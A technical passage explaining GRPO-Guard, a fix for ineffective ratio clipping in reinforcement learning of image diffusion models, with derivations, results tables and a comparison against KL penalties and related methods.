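GRPO already restrains each update by clipping the probability ratio between the current model and the recent version that generated the image. If the image has a positive advantage, training raises this ratio, but once it exceeds 1 + ε, the clipped term contributes no gradient to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the ratio, and the gradient disappears once it falls below 1 − ε.

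In *GRPO-Guard*, which introduces the method of that name in VeRL-Omni's library, Jing Wang, Jiajun Liang and colleagues found that the upper clipping limit had no effect in Flow-GRPO. When they counted clipped steps during training, none had a ratio above 1 + ε. Many ratios fell below 1 − ε, but only at the last trained step. Clipping therefore didn't limit updates that favoured high-scoring images at any noise level.

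#### Why the upper limit never took effect

Write Δμ for the difference between the old and new means, s for the standard deviation of the step's noise, and ε_t for the random noise drawn at that step. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log r_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\varepsilon_t}{s}$$

The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative, so the logarithm is negative on average. *GRPO-Guard* attributes the problem to this shift, but the shift alone can't explain it, because a true probability ratio averages exactly 1 over samples from the old model.

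The missing piece may be the averaging described earlier. VeRL-Omni's code divides the log-probability by the number of values in the latent image, d. If m is the typical difference between old and new predictions, in units of the noise, the averaged logarithm becomes

$$-\frac{m^2}{2}+\frac{m\,z}{\sqrt d}$$

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Its largest possible value for a given z is z²/(2d). With d = 65,536 and Flow-GRPO's limit of ε = 0.0001, crossing the upper limit requires z to exceed 3.6. That happens about once in 7,000 steps, even with the most favourable m. The lower limit is much easier to cross, since an m of about 0.014 is enough for a typical draw. Late steps have the least noise and so the largest m, which fits the observation that clipping occurred only at the end.

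Wang, Liang and colleagues also looked at how an over-optimised model predicted the finished image at each step. At the noisiest steps, its predictions already showed a fixed, simple layout with only the main subject. At the last steps, it could no longer refine detail, and noise remained in the image.

#### The repair and its results

GRPO-Guard adds back the negative term and multiplies the result by the noise level, which leaves only −Δμ·ε_t. This quantity is centred on zero and no longer depends directly on the noise schedule, so both limits take effect at every step. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by its step size. Across steps, the largest gradients were about 20 times the smallest in Flow-GRPO, but only about 2.5 times the smallest in GRPO-Guard.

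The table compares runs of equal length, all without a KL penalty. Quality is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the base model scores 1.

| Model and training task | Task score, original | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, original | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
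| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, objects | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The original method was Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX. Quality improved in every row at nearly the same task score. Human evaluators also preferred GRPO-Guard when they compared 100 pairs on each of the object and text tasks. But on the first task, quality still ended 11% below the base model's, so clipping did not prevent over-optimisation even when it worked. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate, a third of Flow-GRPO's on Stable Diffusion, which may explain part of the improvement.

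An ablation on text rendering tested the changes in turn. Correcting the shift slowed the loss of quality considerably. Equalising the scale across steps slowed it further, but reward also grew slightly more slowly.

#### Clipping and KL together

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares four set-ups on text rendering: Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, each with and without a KL penalty at β = 0.04. Adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed learning substantially. Without the penalty, GRPO-Guard learned faster and more steadily than Flow-GRPO did with it, and when both had the penalty, GRPO-Guard still had the higher quality score. These are training curves for one task at one value of β, so they don't show whether a weaker penalty would have closed the gap.

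Clipping restarts its comparison with each new batch of images, so it limits how far the model moves per batch, whereas a KL penalty towards the frozen base limits the total distance. Suppose every update shifts the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian step by 0.01 standard deviations in the same direction. The KL divergence between successive versions is only 0.00005, but after 1,000 updates the mean has moved by 10 standard deviations and the divergence from the base model is 50. Clipping allows this drift if each update stays within its limits, but the KL penalty grows with the square of the total distance.

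GRPO-Guard cuts large updates short, though the supplement describes it as identifying and cutting short potentially harmful ones. If a reward consistently favours a flaw, small updates can still teach the model that flaw, as the results on the object task suggest.

### How the approaches compare

Most of these methods can work alongside a KL penalty, and DFR already includes one. In the last column of the table, "tuned penalty" means that the researchers varied the penalty's strength before making the comparison.

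| Approach | What it holds in place | Extra cost | Tested against a tuned KL penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRL | Denoising accuracy on a fixed dataset | A dataset and extra denoising passes, but no reference network | Yes for video, not for images |
| DFR | The range of finished images for each prompt | 3–9% more time per training step, plus tuning a second weight | Yes, on objects and text |
| DiverseGRPO | Early denoising steps and variety within each group | DreamSim distances and clustering for every group | No, its baseline had no penalty |
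| Annealed Importance Guidance | The base model's early steps during generation | Up to twice the generation time | Yes, but the penalty acted directly only on the last step |
| GRPO-Guard | The size of each update | Very little | No, one strength on one task |
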